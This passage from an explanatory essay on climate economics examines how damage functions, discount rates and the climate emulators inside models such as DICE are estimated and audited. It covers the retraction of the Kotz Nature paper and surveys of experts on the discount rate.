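Keen and colleagues reject the premise that comparing regions today can show what warming would do to the economy. Alaska and Maryland produced about $65,000 and $68,000 per person in 2020 despite their very different climates, and the economist Richard Tol has used this pair to argue that climate is not a main driver of income. But Alaska can buy grain from Iowa. If Iowa becomes too hot to grow grain, farmers further north may lack the topsoil to make up the loss, and the world as a whole cannot import grain. Some future combinations of heat and humidity also exist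 nowhere today, so there is no region to compare them with. More data would not solve either problem, because the method would still compare regions that trade with each other in today's climate.

### Regressions on past weather

Many newer estimates come from comparing a country's economic growth in unusually hot years with its growth in other years, which avoids comparing different countries with each other. Researchers then have to extrapolate from single hot years to a permanently hotter climate, and the result depends heavily on whether heat affects the level of output or its growth.

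Let *T* be the temperature above its old norm, *g* the growth rate and β the sensitivity to heat. The two possibilities are

$$\text{level effect: } g_t = g_0 - \beta\,(T_t - T_{t-1})$$

$$\text{growth effect: } g_t = g_0 - \beta\,T_t$$

Suppose a country's economy normally grows by 2% a year, each degree of warming lowers growth by one percentage point, and the country warms permanently by 1°C. Under a level effect, growth falls to 1% for one year and then returns to 2%, which leaves the country about 1% poorer than it would have been. Under a growth effect, the economy grows by 1% every year, and after 50 years the country is 39% poorer than it would have been. The first year is the same in both cases. Researchers can tell them apart by the year after a *temporary* hot spell, when only a level effect produces a rebound, but a small rebound is hard to find in data as noisy as national growth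 rates.

Damage estimates depend heavily on whether researchers treat warming as slowing economic growth or as lowering the level of income. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) treated it as slowing growth and projected that unmitigated warming would cut average world income by about 23% by 2100. Other researchers read the same kind of evidence as an effect on the level of income and found that a permanent rise of 1°C would lower income by at most 3%.

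Growth effects can also produce strange results. Harding, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues consider a projection in which some countries gain from warming. Climate change makes the world richer in the long run in this projection, because the winners' gains can compound without limit while no country can lose more than everything it has. They attribute the extreme spread of such projections to leaving out standard growth theory, in which an economy knocked off its growth path tends to return to it.

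Bigger estimates have come from studying changes in global temperature. Country-by-country regressions usually remove whatever affected every country in the same year, to avoid attributing a world recession to the weather. Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, argue that this also removes the common effect of a warmer planet. They instead measured how world output changed after unexpected rises in global temperature, using data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019 and on 43 countries back to 1860. In the first data set, a rise of 1°C lowers output per person by 14% after six years, when the effect is largest. Because the extra warmth partly fades over those years, a permanent rise would do more harm. They estimate its cost at 22% in the first data set and 34% in the second.

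The same method, applied to each country's own temperature, gave a loss of only about 3%, which was not statistically significant. Bilal and Känzig attribute the difference mostly to extreme weather. Global temperature, and ocean temperature in particular, predicts heat, drought, high winds and heavy rain much better than local temperature does. These extremes account for about half of the estimated effect. When they put the result into a growth model, warming that reaches 3°C by 2100 reduces output by 53% (95% interval: 29% to 77%), and the social cost of carbon exceeds $1,200 a tonne.

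The mechanism is plausible, and Neal (2025) found something similar. Adding global weather to the regressions raised the projected loss in 2100 from about 11% to about 40% in a very high-emissions scenario. It also lowered the optimal warming in a recent IAM from about 2.7°C to 1.7°C. But there is only one global temperature series, so anything else that happened worldwide in the warm years could distort the result. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and got similar estimates when they excluded El Niño years and volcanic eruptions. They still have to assume that natural temperature fluctuations are a good guide to the effects of permanent warming, including warming beyond their range.

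The main estimates are therefore very far apart, even after allowing for the fact that they don't all measure the same thing:

| Source | Estimated loss of output | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Original DICE | 1.33% | 3°C |
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 3.12% | 3°C |
| Howard and Sterner | 6.7% to 9% | 3°C |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | 23% by 2100 | Unmitigated |
| Neal | About 40% in 2100 | Very high emissions |
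| Bilal and Känzig | 53% by 2100 | 3°C, counting only the 2°C after 2024 |

The middle figures are reportedly the range from *Methodology Matters* (Howard and Sterner, 2025), a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Pooling studies averages out some of their individual errors but not the ones they share, and Howard and Sterner note that earlier meta-analyses of global damage differed widely in their results. The gap between DICE's estimate and Bilal and Känzig's is somewhat larger than it looks, because DICE's loss for going from 1°C to 3°C is only 2.8%, about a nineteenth of theirs.

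By comparison, many technical improvements are small. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a November 2026 working paper by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, accounts for some seasons warming faster than others. This increased the estimated damage to mid-century growth by about 16%, which would be a notable correction in most fields.

### Why similar data give such different answers

Economists in this field mostly use the same national accounts and similar temperature records, but their damage estimates diverge widely. Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) discuss why in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Weather explains very little of the variation in economic growth. When they reran the Burke, Hsiang and Miguel regression, temperature and rainfall accounted for about 0.3% of the variation that remained after they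 allowed for differences between countries, years and national trends. Wars, commodity prices and banking crises matter far more. Models with very different implications for 2100 can therefore fit the past almost equally well and are hard to tell apart with the usual statistical tests. Researchers also cannot observe how a country would have grown without climate change.

To get round this, they used the IMF's growth forecasts, which do not systematically take account of the coming weather. They checked this first and found that temperature predicts actual growth but mostly doesn't predict the forecasts made a year or more ahead. They then subtracted the losses implied by nine damage functions from the forecasts for five-year windows between 2011 and 2019. A good damage function should bring the forecasts closer to actual growth.

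The forecasts missed by an average of 6.25% of a country's starting output. Howard and Sterner's function reduced the average miss by 0.36 percentage points, the most of the nine functions, and DICE-2023 reduced it by 0.06 points. Bilal and Känzig's function increased it by 0.25 points. It implied stagnation or contraction for some countries that grew normally, including Canada and Japan.

This is useful evidence against the largest estimates, at least over short periods, but weak evidence for any of the others. IMF forecasts have been too optimistic since the 1970s, and correcting for the average optimism reduced the error by 0.56 points, more than any damage function did. A function that predicts losses everywhere can improve the forecasts just by offsetting that optimism. The climate signal is also tiny. Global warming rose from about 0.9°C to 1.1°C between 2014 and 2019. In DICE, that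 lowers output by 0.14%, which is too small a loss for a test with errors of 6% to confirm. Emmerling and colleagues found that Bilal and Känzig's function even improved the forecasts when they looked at the cumulative error after five years, and they say that their method can't settle how damage builds up over decades.

### The Kotz retraction

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature*. They related regional economic growth to changes in temperature and rainfall, and projected that within 26 years income would be 19% lower than it would be without climate change, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. News reports featured their estimate of $38 trillion a year in damage by 2049. People accessed the article more than 300,000 times, and central banks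 based scenarios on it.

*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025, which Retraction Watch (2025) describes. One set of critics noticed that the projected loss for 2100, 62%, was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, and traced the difference to anomalies in Uzbekistan's economic data. Without Uzbekistan, the result was close to the earlier estimates. A regression gives great weight to extreme values, so a false boom or slump in a few regions can change the estimated effect of temperature for the whole world.

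The other critique came from Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself. He argued that the original analysis overstated how much independent information its data contained. Regions in the same economic zone tend to boom and slump together, so data from ten of them may provide little more information than data from one. Schötz found that, with a proper correction for this, the results were no longer statistically significant.

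Kotz, Levermann and Wenz broadly accepted the criticisms. They corrected the data, changed their method and posted a new version the same month. The central estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, but the range widened to between 6% and 31%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the three retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took full responsibility, thanked their critics by name and said they would submit a new version for peer review. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored many strong correlations between distant regions. The three replied that the correlations faded with distance.

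The Uzbek data may have mattered even though the central estimate changed little. The revision changed the data and the method together, so their effects could have partly cancelled out.

The field corrected the error, and the people responsible behaved well. But the critiques took 16 months to appear, and critics noticed the error because the result conflicted with earlier estimates. Solomon Hsiang, one of the critics, had co-written the 2015 study that projected a 23% loss. Comparing new results with old ones is a good way to find an unusual mistake, but it can't reveal a mistake that the older studies share, and a data error that happened to produce a loss of 20% in 2100 might still be in the literature.

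### Asking the experts

With so little to measure, another option is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting specialists' judgements as numbers or probabilities. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 people from economics, other social sciences, natural science and engineering, including himself, and 18 gave figures. Roughgarden and Schneider reproduce the data. These are the average best guesses for the loss of world output:

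| Group | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| All respondents | 3.6% | 10.4% |

The natural scientists expected roughly nine or ten times as much damage as the mainstream economists. Schneider and Lane's later figure of 20 to 30 times doesn't fit these averages. It may come from Nordhaus's remark that economists outside environmental economics saw about one thirtieth as much potential for a calamity.

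The groups were also very small. The natural scientists' figures equal the average of two respondents, who expected losses of 21% and 5% at 3°C. The environmental economists' figures match the average of three, who said 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. The one answer of 16.3% accounts for most of the apparent gap between environmental economists and other economists. Another natural scientist declined to give numbers, and marvelled that economists could translate a single global temperature into an economic loss.

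Their answers nevertheless had a large effect on policy through Nordhaus's analysis of uncertainty in DICE. He used a trimmed mean, which drops the three highest and three lowest estimates. Trimming is a standard precaution against outliers, but here it removed every natural scientist's estimate. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' estimates into DICE, the optimal carbon tax came out about six times as high.

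Howard and Sylvan (2016) sent a survey to 1,103 experts on the economics of climate change, received 365 completed replies, and found that expected damage had risen since the 1990s. The average expected loss was roughly 10% of output, according to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*, and respondents saw a chance of more than 20% that the loss would reach a catastrophic 25%. DICE-2023 puts the loss at 3.12%, well below what these economists expected almost a decade earlier.

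In February 2026, the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*. The Exeter team collected anonymous judgements from 68 climate scientists in 12 countries through a survey and workshops, and found strong agreement that current damage functions underestimate the risk. The scientists thought that most harm comes from local extremes that barely affect the global average, and that shocks would spread through trade, finance and migration until they undermined growth. For example, agriculture is about 4% of world output, but its collapse would reduce output by far more than 4%.

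The report's new damage functions are severe. Altiorem's summary, *Recalibrating climate risk*, gives a loss of 44% to 88% of output at 3°C. This range comes from combining several possible curves, informed by the judgements of the 68 scientists. It therefore depends partly on which curves the Exeter team chose, and shouldn't be read as a poll of what the scientists expect. Since the participants were all climate scientists, the exercise also can't show whether economists would have answered differently. The exercise is better evidence that climate scientists distrust the existing functions than that the loss will be 44% or more.

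Neither economists nor climate scientists can show expertise on damage by the tests of accuracy and demonstration, because nobody has a track record at 3°C. Both groups also make their most important claims outside their own fields. Nordhaus treated 87% of the American economy as safe, which is a claim about how factories and offices depend on their physical surroundings. An economist in the 1994 survey also went beyond economics when dismissing the loss of species with the words "I don't care about ants except for drugs". Climate scientists make a claim about economics when they predict that shocks will spread through credit markets and end economic growth.

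A better survey would ask each group only about the parts of the problem it can answer. Climate scientists could estimate how often a given region will have lethal heat, agronomists how that heat would affect harvests, and economists how far trade and substitution would reduce the loss. Keen and colleagues complain that Nordhaus did not encourage his respondents to stay within their own fields, and the same complaint seems to apply to the Exeter exercise. Someone would still have to combine the answers, and Rising and colleagues find that no institution yet exists that could support such collaboration.

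Even if the two professions cooperated perfectly, part of the 1994 gap would remain. Roughgarden and Schneider found that respondents who expected large losses also tended to attribute more of the loss to things outside the national accounts, such as ecosystems that nobody buys or sells. So the professions disagreed about what should count as damage as well as about what would happen.

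## How much of the answer is an ethical judgement?

Even people who agreed on every estimate of damage could disagree about the price of carbon. Much of the harm from a tonne emitted today will fall on people not yet born, and a modeller has to decide how much weight to give their losses relative to costs people pay now. The social cost of carbon in DICE-2023 is $32 a tonne at a discount rate of 5% and $485 at 1%. The choice of rate depends partly on a moral judgement and partly on a forecast, and economists use a short formula to separate the two.

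### The Ramsey rule

The formula comes from a theory of saving that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

$$r = \rho + \varphi \times g$$

Here *r* is the discount rate on consumption, ρ is the pure rate of time preference, φ is the elasticity of marginal utility and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. DICE discounts a future loss by ρ because it comes later and by φ × *g* because people will be richer by then.

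In the working paper on DICE-2023, the rate of pure time preference (ρ) is 1%, the elasticity of marginal utility (φ) is 1.5, and the discount rate averages 3.9% over the century, which implies growth of about 1.9% a year. So about three quarters of the discounting comes from expecting future people to be richer, and the rest from giving their well-being less weight.

Setting ρ above zero means making the moral judgement that well-being matters less the later it comes. At 1.5% a year, the value in the previous version of DICE, well-being a century away counts 77% less than the same well-being today, and at 0.5% it counts 39% less. Anyone who accepts 1.5% must also accept that preventing one death now is about as good as preventing four equally bad deaths in a hundred years.

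The moral claim in φ concerns inequality. If φ is zero, only total consumption matters, and if it is infinite, only the worst-off matter. A higher φ usually makes people do less about climate change, which may seem odd. Someone who strongly dislikes inequality, and expects our descendants to be much richer than we are, will be reluctant to make sacrifices for them. The argument reverses if people grow poorer. With DICE's values and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, the discount rate would be −0.5%, and future losses would count for more than present ones. (Economists also use φ to work out how much risk of extinction faster growth from AI could justify.)

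*A philosopher's guide to discounting* (Mintz-Woo 2021) gives the usual ranges as 0 to 1.5% for ρ and 0.5 to 4 for φ. If consumption grows by 2% a year, moving ρ across its range changes the discount rate by 1.5 percentage points, while moving φ across its range changes it by 7 percentage points. Philosophers have nevertheless written mostly about ρ.

The remaining term, *g*, is a forecast. Holding it fixed shows roughly how much the ethics alone can change the price. Suppose everyone accepts growth of 1.9%, along with DICE's physics and damage function. Someone who sets ρ at zero and φ at 1 gets a discount rate of 1.9% and, interpolating between DICE's published results, a carbon price of about $200 a tonne. Someone who sets ρ at 1.5% and φ at 2 gets a rate of 5.3% and a price below $32. Both pairs of values are within the usual ranges, and the prices differ by a factor of more than six.

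### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change that recommended much stronger action than Nordhaus did. Stern set ρ at 0.1%, φ at 1 and growth at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with Nordhaus's long-term rate of 4.5%. A loss of $1,000 a century from now is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and $12 at Nordhaus's. In DICE-2023, Stern's rate would give a carbon price of more than $300 a tonne, and Nordhaus's about $40.

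Stern derived the low value of ρ from impartiality. A person's date of birth seems no better a reason for discounting their suffering than their place of birth, a view Ramsey shared. The remaining 0.1% allows for the chance that humanity dies out and nobody is left to benefit.

The economist Partha Dasgupta objected that Stern was inconsistent, because he took φ from consumers' behaviour but ignored their behaviour when choosing ρ. Stern could defend treating the two differently if φ were a fact about how quickly people tire of extra consumption, but in climate policy φ compares people born generations apart, and Mintz-Woo points out that nobody can measure utility across people. If φ is also a moral choice, someone could share Stern's impartiality between generations without accepting his low discount rate. They could keep his ρ but choose a φ of 2 out of concern for equality. With growth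 of 1.9%, this gives a discount rate of 3.9%, the same as the average in the DICE working paper.

Nordhaus's best argument treats climate policy as an investment that must compete with others. A dollar that earns 4.5% a year grows to $82 in a century, while a dollar spent on a climate project that returns 2% a year produces about $7 of benefits. Our descendants would presumably prefer the $82, and we can accept this argument while caring about them as much as about ourselves. However, it only works if somebody makes the other investment, leaves it alone for a hundred years and passes it on to the people harmed by the warming. It also assumes that money can make up for what they lose.

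Nordhaus also has to choose which market rate to use. Drupp and colleagues cite average returns since 1900, after inflation, of about 0.8% a year on short-term government debt and 1.8% on government bonds. Riskier investments have paid more. In an ideal economy the return on investment would equal ρ + φ × *g*, but in real economies taxes and other distortions make the two differ.

It is also doubtful that market rates reveal a moral view. Barrage and Nordhaus write that they set ρ and φ to match market outcomes, and that this makes no case for the justice of those outcomes, just as a marine biologist doesn't judge the eating habits of whales. That is a good defence of the baseline run, which predicts what people will do. It is a weaker defence of the optimal policy, which is chosen by ranking futures by welfare, or of a carbon price that governments use to choose regulations, because recommending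 a policy requires some view of what is good for people.

The 2023 DICE working paper lowered ρ, the rate at which the model discounts future well-being, from the 1.5% used in DICE-2016 to 1%, because market interest rates had fallen. This makes sense as a description of markets, but as a moral judgement it means that the well-being of people a century from now went from counting 23% as much as ours to 37% because borrowing had become cheaper.

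A single market rate can't determine two moral parameters. With growth of 1.9%, a discount rate of 3.9% is consistent with a ρ of 0.1% and a φ of 2, which reflect the views of someone who is almost impartial between generations and dislikes inequality. It is equally consistent with a ρ of 2% and a φ of 1, which reflect the views of someone who cares much less about the future.

The market side's best reply appeals to democracy. *The Environmental Impacts of the Coronavirus* argues against Stern that people plainly don't treat distant strangers as equals, since aid budgets tend to be below 1% of national income. It also says that democracy relies on people's actual preferences, not idealised ones. Mintz-Woo adds that only the preferences of living people can be observed. But people have more than one kind of preference. The same governments that spend little on aid also adopted the Paris targets,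 and saving for retirement doesn't show how much someone thinks strangers in 2150 should count.

### A survey of specialists

To find out what specialists as a group believe, Drupp and colleagues wrote in 2014 to 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They asked each person to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects whose effects would last more than a hundred years. They analysed answers from 197 people, of whom 185 gave figures, including 173 who gave one for φ. Hänsel and colleagues put the views of these 173 into DICE.

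| Question | Median | Mean | Most common answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2% | −2% to 5% |
| Pure rate of time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (φ) | 1 | 1.35 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 2% | 0% to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 2% | 0% to 10% |

They also asked for the lowest and highest discount rates each specialist would be comfortable recommending. For 77% of the specialists, this range included 2%. It included Stern's 1.4% for 58% and Nordhaus's 4.5% for 31%.

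Nordhaus's position is less unusual than the survey suggests, because the survey asked about discount rates for payoffs without risk. Barrage and Nordhaus start from the same 2% rate and reach 4.5% only by adding a risk premium. Whether that premium is right depends mainly on how climate investments perform when the economy does badly, so much of the remaining disagreement is about finance, not ethics.

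The specialists agreed much less about the reasons for their rates. Putting the median answers into the Ramsey rule gives 0.5% + 1 × 1.6%, or 2.1%, close to the 2% they recommended. But when Drupp and colleagues applied the rule to each person's own answers, the median was 3%, and only 36 people had recommended the rate that their own answers implied. Many departed from the rule for good reasons, such as uncertainty about growth, which is a reason to set more aside for the future. Still, anyone using the survey has to choose between the 2% that specialists recommended and the 3% that their answers imply. In DICE-2023, the carbon price is $176 at 2% and $87 at 3%.

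### What a median of moral opinions shows

Taking the median makes sense for the growth forecasts because each specialist is estimating the same future fact, some of their errors should cancel out, and the forecasts can eventually be checked against actual growth. It is harder to justify for ρ, because no observation could show that 0.5% is the right value.

If there is a moral truth about time preference, and specialists have some ability to perceive it, their median is evidence of it. But their answers look more like a disagreement between camps than like imprecise estimates of one true value. The most common answer was zero, 38% chose 0.1% or less, and the rest ranged up to 8%. The median of 0.5% falls between people who think that when something happens doesn't matter morally and people who think it matters a lot, and that particular number is hard to argue for.

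The median is easier to defend as a compromise, because a government that has to pick one discount rate can reasonably prefer one that three quarters of specialists would accept. But the compromise would be among the survey's respondents, 91% of whom were men and almost half of whom worked in Europe. The Europeans recommended 1.9% on average and everyone else 2.6%. In DICE-2023, moving from the lower rate to the higher one cuts the social cost of carbon from about $200 to about $120 a tonne, even though where an economist lives is no reason to give future people more or less moral weight.

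### Who should choose the number?

Several respondents doubted that the choice was theirs to make. One wrote that "economists have very little special expertise in knowing the 'right' number". *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* reports a survey of philosophers, the obvious alternative. Their answers were similar to the economists'. According to *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action, but stress ethical considerations* (2023), 91% were comfortable with a rate of 2%, although the philosophers wanted to give more weight to future generations. This strengthens the case for 2% as a compromise, but gives less support to any particular ρ or φ, since people can reach 2% from very different starting points.

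Mintz-Woo (2018), in *Moral uncertainty over policy evaluation*, argues that a government should give more weight to the intuitions of people who have worked with the parameters, whose intuitions would be better informed because they know what happens when the values change. On this view, neither moral philosophers nor the general public should set the values. Philosophers have arguments for special values, such as a ρ of zero, but none that would pick out a φ of 1.7 over 1.5. Mintz-Woo worries that they will favour the special values just because they know how to argue for them.

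This would make expertise on the model a kind of moral expertise, which seems too hasty. Someone who has run DICE a thousand times knows that raising φ from 1 to 2 greatly lowers the carbon price, but they can explain this to a parliamentary committee in an afternoon. The committee then has the relevant knowledge without the profession's habits. Modellers may also learn from long practice which values their colleagues consider normal, without learning which values are right.

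Drupp and colleagues defend a role for specialists by comparing them to members of the committees that set interest rates. But a central bank usually has an inflation target, and everyone can see when it misses, whereas no later event would show that a committee had chosen the wrong pure rate of time preference (ρ).

Voters have a better claim to decide what their country should value, but few of them have a view about φ, and future people can't vote. One respondent suggested getting around the first problem by showing policymakers a set of possible paths for consumption, temperature and the distribution of income, and letting them choose. They could then judge the outcomes without having to set the parameters. Whoever drew up the list of paths would still have a lot of influence over the choice.

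### Value choices that are harder to see

The discount rate is an explicit parameter with a long literature, but other value choices affect the carbon price without appearing as a number that anyone can question.

DICE has a single average consumer for the whole world, so a dollar lost by a poor farmer counts the same as a dollar lost by a rich banker. Yet with a φ of 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about 32 times as much to someone who consumes a tenth as much. Barrage and Nordhaus use this principle to discount losses to richer descendants, but DICE does not apply it to rich and poor people alive in the same year.

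The standard remedy is equity weights, which multiply each loss by a factor that is larger for poorer people. One argument against them is that governments can help the poor more cheaply through taxes and aid, but this is a good reason to ignore inequality only if governments actually provide that help. Bistline, Budolfson and Francis (2020), in *Deepening transparency about value-laden assumptions in energy and environmental modelling*, found that two of the three models behind the US government's carbon price could apply equity weights between countries, but that official reports gave equity no significant weight. None of the three could apply them within countries, and their makers implicitly assumed that rich and poor households in the same country lose the same share of their income.

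Some models with several regions use Negishi weights, which have roughly the opposite effect. Without them, the optimal policy would move large amounts of money from rich regions to poor ones, because a dollar does more good in a poor region. The weights prevent this by making an extra dollar count equally in every region. Bistline and colleagues note that model documentation, where it mentions the weights at all, tends to use phrases such as "equalising the shadow price of capital". Such phrases don't make clear that the weights also give less value to lives lost in poor countries than to lives lost in rich ones.

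The same thing can happen whenever a modeller ties the value of a life to income. Suppose the modeller values a life at 100 times a country's average yearly income. A death is then counted as a loss of $6 million where people earn $60,000 and $200,000 where they earn $2,000, so thirty deaths in the poor country count as much as one in the rich country. An equity weight with a φ of 1 would exactly cancel this difference.

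*The mortality cost of carbon* partly avoids the problem by estimating the extra deaths that emissions cause, without pricing or discounting them. Readers get separate figures for deaths and money and can decide how to compare them. Counting deaths still involves the moral view that every death counts the same wherever and whenever it happens, but that view is more popular. A full cost-benefit analysis still requires someone to convert the deaths into money.

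DICE also treats nature as replaceable. The model has only one good, so enough extra output can make up for any lost forest. If forests become scarcer while manufactured goods become more plentiful, people will probably value forests more. If a forest's value relative to other goods rises by 1% a year, its discount rate should in effect be one percentage point lower. Specialists in the survey who raised this issue recommended rates almost one percentage point lower than others did. Mintz-Woo thinks that modellers can include this effect by raising the value of avoided damage over time. This would not satisfy someone who thinks that an ecosystem matters even if nobody values it.

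### Publishing the value choices

Bistline and colleagues argue that modellers should publish their value judgements as well as their code. They recommend running each model across the reasonable values of every contested assumption, describing the assumptions in plain English, and involving ethicists and the people who will use the results. They consider discounting a success because researchers, though they still disagree about the rate, routinely report results for several, as Barrage and Nordhaus do. Researchers have not routinely done the same for equity weights.

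The proposal would let a finance ministry with its own view on φ find the price that matches it. But five discount rates, three equity weights and three ways of valuing lives already give 45 prices, and Bistline and colleagues acknowledge that such a spread could make people doubt that modelling is useful at all. A regulator also needs a single price and may well use whichever one the modellers list first.

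In *Deliberating beyond evidence*, Vecchione (2012) proposes that policymakers first state their values and commitments and expose them to challenge, and only then look for modelling assumptions that match. This makes it harder to hide a political choice behind a technical result, but it requires politicians to commit themselves before they know what sacrifices their values will require.

One objection to both proposals is that users can't always change the values without changing the rest of the model. In DICE, ρ and φ determine how much people save as well as how much future losses count. When Barrage and Nordhaus lower the discount rate, people in the model save more, the economy grows faster and early emissions rise. In the working paper, the world emits 48.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 at a discount rate of 1%, compared with 43.4 billion at 5%. A user who only wanted to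 give future people more weight would also change the forecast of how people behave today. A modeller could fix this by using one set of parameters for behaviour and another for welfare.

Judgements about inequality are harder to separate out. DICE does not divide households by income, so users who care about poor households have no setting to change. They would need a different model, one that divides the world's consumers by income and estimates who bears the damage and who pays for cutting emissions.

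## Does specialist knowledge survive being put into the model?

Physics should be the easiest field to build into an integrated model. Climate scientists have well-tested theory, long records of measurements and dozens of large computer models, so they can check whether a simplified climate module behaves as it should. Nobody can check a damage function or a discount rate this way. If DICE loses specialist knowledge even in its physics, it has probably also lost it in the parts that are harder to check.

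### Shrinking a climate model

A large climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a three-dimensional grid and calculates how heat, air and water move between the cells. It is far too slow to use inside DICE, whose optimiser has to try many policies. Modellers instead use an emulator, a handful of equations that approximate the large model's overall behaviour.

To make an emulator of the carbon cycle, researchers add a sudden pulse of carbon dioxide to the large model, record how much is still in the air each year, and fit a curve to the record:

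$$\text{share left after } t \text{ years} = a_0 + \sum_i a_i \, 2^{-t/h_i}$$

The share $a_0$ stays in the air permanently, and each share $a_i$ halves every $h_i$ years. *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?* (Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2020) compares the values in several models. In the curve that best fits the large climate models, 22% stays permanently, 22% halves every 277 years, 28% every 25 years and 28% every 3 years, so 41% of the pulse is still in the air after a century. In DICE-2016, the version before the current one, 22% stayed permanently, 41% halved every 851 years and 37% every 9 years, which leaves 60% after a century.

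The curve depends on which experiment the modeller tries to match. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a pulse of the same size that left only 30% of its carbon in the air after a century, probably because it entered preindustrial air, when the oceans and forests had absorbed less. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) advises modellers to choose the experiment that suits their purpose, including whether they want average or extreme behaviour. Hänsel and colleagues say that Nordhaus's carbon cycle suited cumulative emissions far above those compatible with the Paris targets. It therefore exaggerated how much each tonne would add to the air if the world cut emissions quickly, which was the relevant scenario for judging whether the targets made sense.

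The curve's other problem is that it is linear, which better numbers could not have fixed. It removes the same share of each tonne of carbon regardless of how much was emitted before. In reality, the ocean absorbs a smaller share as emissions accumulate, because warmer water holds less carbon dioxide and dissolved carbon dioxide uses up the carbonate that helps seawater absorb more.

### Three audits

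Calel and Stainforth (2017), in *On the physics of three integrated assessment models*, tested the temperature equations of FUND, PAGE and two versions of DICE. They gave every model the same radiative forcing up to 2300, so that neither the economy nor the carbon cycle could cause differences. The forecasts still differed by up to 0.39°C in 2100 and 1.61°C in 2300. In one fairly high scenario, some models passed 4°C, at dates ranging from 2179 to 2296, and others never did.

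Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, is the best-known number in climate science, and all of the models had it about right. Their values were between 2.5°C and 3.2°C, close to the scientific estimate of 3°C. The models were less accurate on less famous numbers, such as the effective heat capacity, which is the energy needed to warm the climate by 1°C for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Their values were between 1.4 and 1.7 billion joules, about twice a central estimate of 0.8 billion from the scientific literature. The literature's range included these values, but they were all on the high side, and too high a heat capacity makes the modelled planet warm too slowly.

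Some changes between versions were hard to explain. In DICE-2013, the deep ocean's heat capacity and the rate at which heat flowed into it both fell by 70%. Physically, this is like removing millions of cubic kilometres of deep water. Calel and Stainforth found no reason for the change except "calibration".

Calel and Stainforth think such things went unnoticed because climate scientists could not easily read the models. The three models used different names and units for the same physical quantities, and some of their parameters had no obvious counterpart in climate science. Calel and Stainforth had to work out a translation table before they could compare the models. They suspect oceanographers could have calculated some of the missing values quite easily from existing measurements if they had known anyone needed them.

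With a discount rate of 5% and Nordhaus's damage function, the gap between the most and least damaging forecasts in the highest scenario was $6 trillion, about a tenth of the average damage. Lowering the discount rate to 2% raised the gap from 0.2% to 6.6% of the value of all future output. The choice of heat capacity therefore has a large effect on the estimated damage, although the choice of discount rate clearly matters more.

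Dietz and colleagues tested the carbon cycle and temperature equations together. They combined emulators of 16 carbon-cycle models with emulators of 16 models of the atmosphere and ocean, which gave 256 climate models, and added 100 billion tonnes of carbon to each. Warming peaked after about ten years and then stayed almost flat. It peaked much later in the economic models, after 55 years in DICE-2013, 68 in PAGE, 128 in FUND and 180 in DICE-2016. On this test, the 2016 revision moved DICE further from climate science.

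They also held emissions constant and measured how much carbon the land and oceans absorbed each year. The amount fell over time in FAIR, which includes saturation, but rose in every economic model except FUND.

Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2021), in *The climate in climate economics*, proposed a standard set of four tests. Two check the carbon cycle and the temperature equations separately, another checks how fast the climate warms as carbon dioxide rises, and the last uses emissions like those that economic models produce. They then kept DICE-2016's climate equations but changed the numbers in them to match the large models. The new version, CDICE, imitated them fairly well. Its carbon cycle is still linear, which Dietz and colleagues consider inadequate. The two groups disagree about how much needed replacing, but both found that DICE-2016 had the wrong numbers.

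The large climate models are also an imperfect standard for judging a module. Calel and Stainforth point out that these models are the ones research groups happened to build, and that as a group they leave out the more extreme possibilities. A module that matches the models' average could still be wrong about the real climate.

### How far the faults moved the answer

Dietz and colleagues kept the economic part of DICE-2016 and replaced its climate equations with FAIR and a temperature model fitted to the large climate models. Prices are in 2010 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

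| Result | DICE-2016 | With the new climate equations |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal carbon price in 2020 | $37 | $30 |
| Warming in 2100 under that policy | 3.5°C | 3.0°C |
| Price in 2020 for the cheapest route to 2°C | $143 | $48 |

The optimal price had been about 24% too high, even though the delay and the missing saturation both lowered it. The delay pushes damage into the future, where discounting shrinks it. In a test that changed only the delay, moving the peak from about ten years to 112 cut the 2020 price from $27 to $18. But DICE-2016 also became too hot in the long run, which raised the price by more than the other faults lowered it. Because the errors partly cancelled, someone who looked only at the price would have had little reason to suspect the physics. Folini and colleagues likewise found that correcting the numbers hardly changed the social cost of carbon but lowered optimal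 long-run warming by almost a degree.

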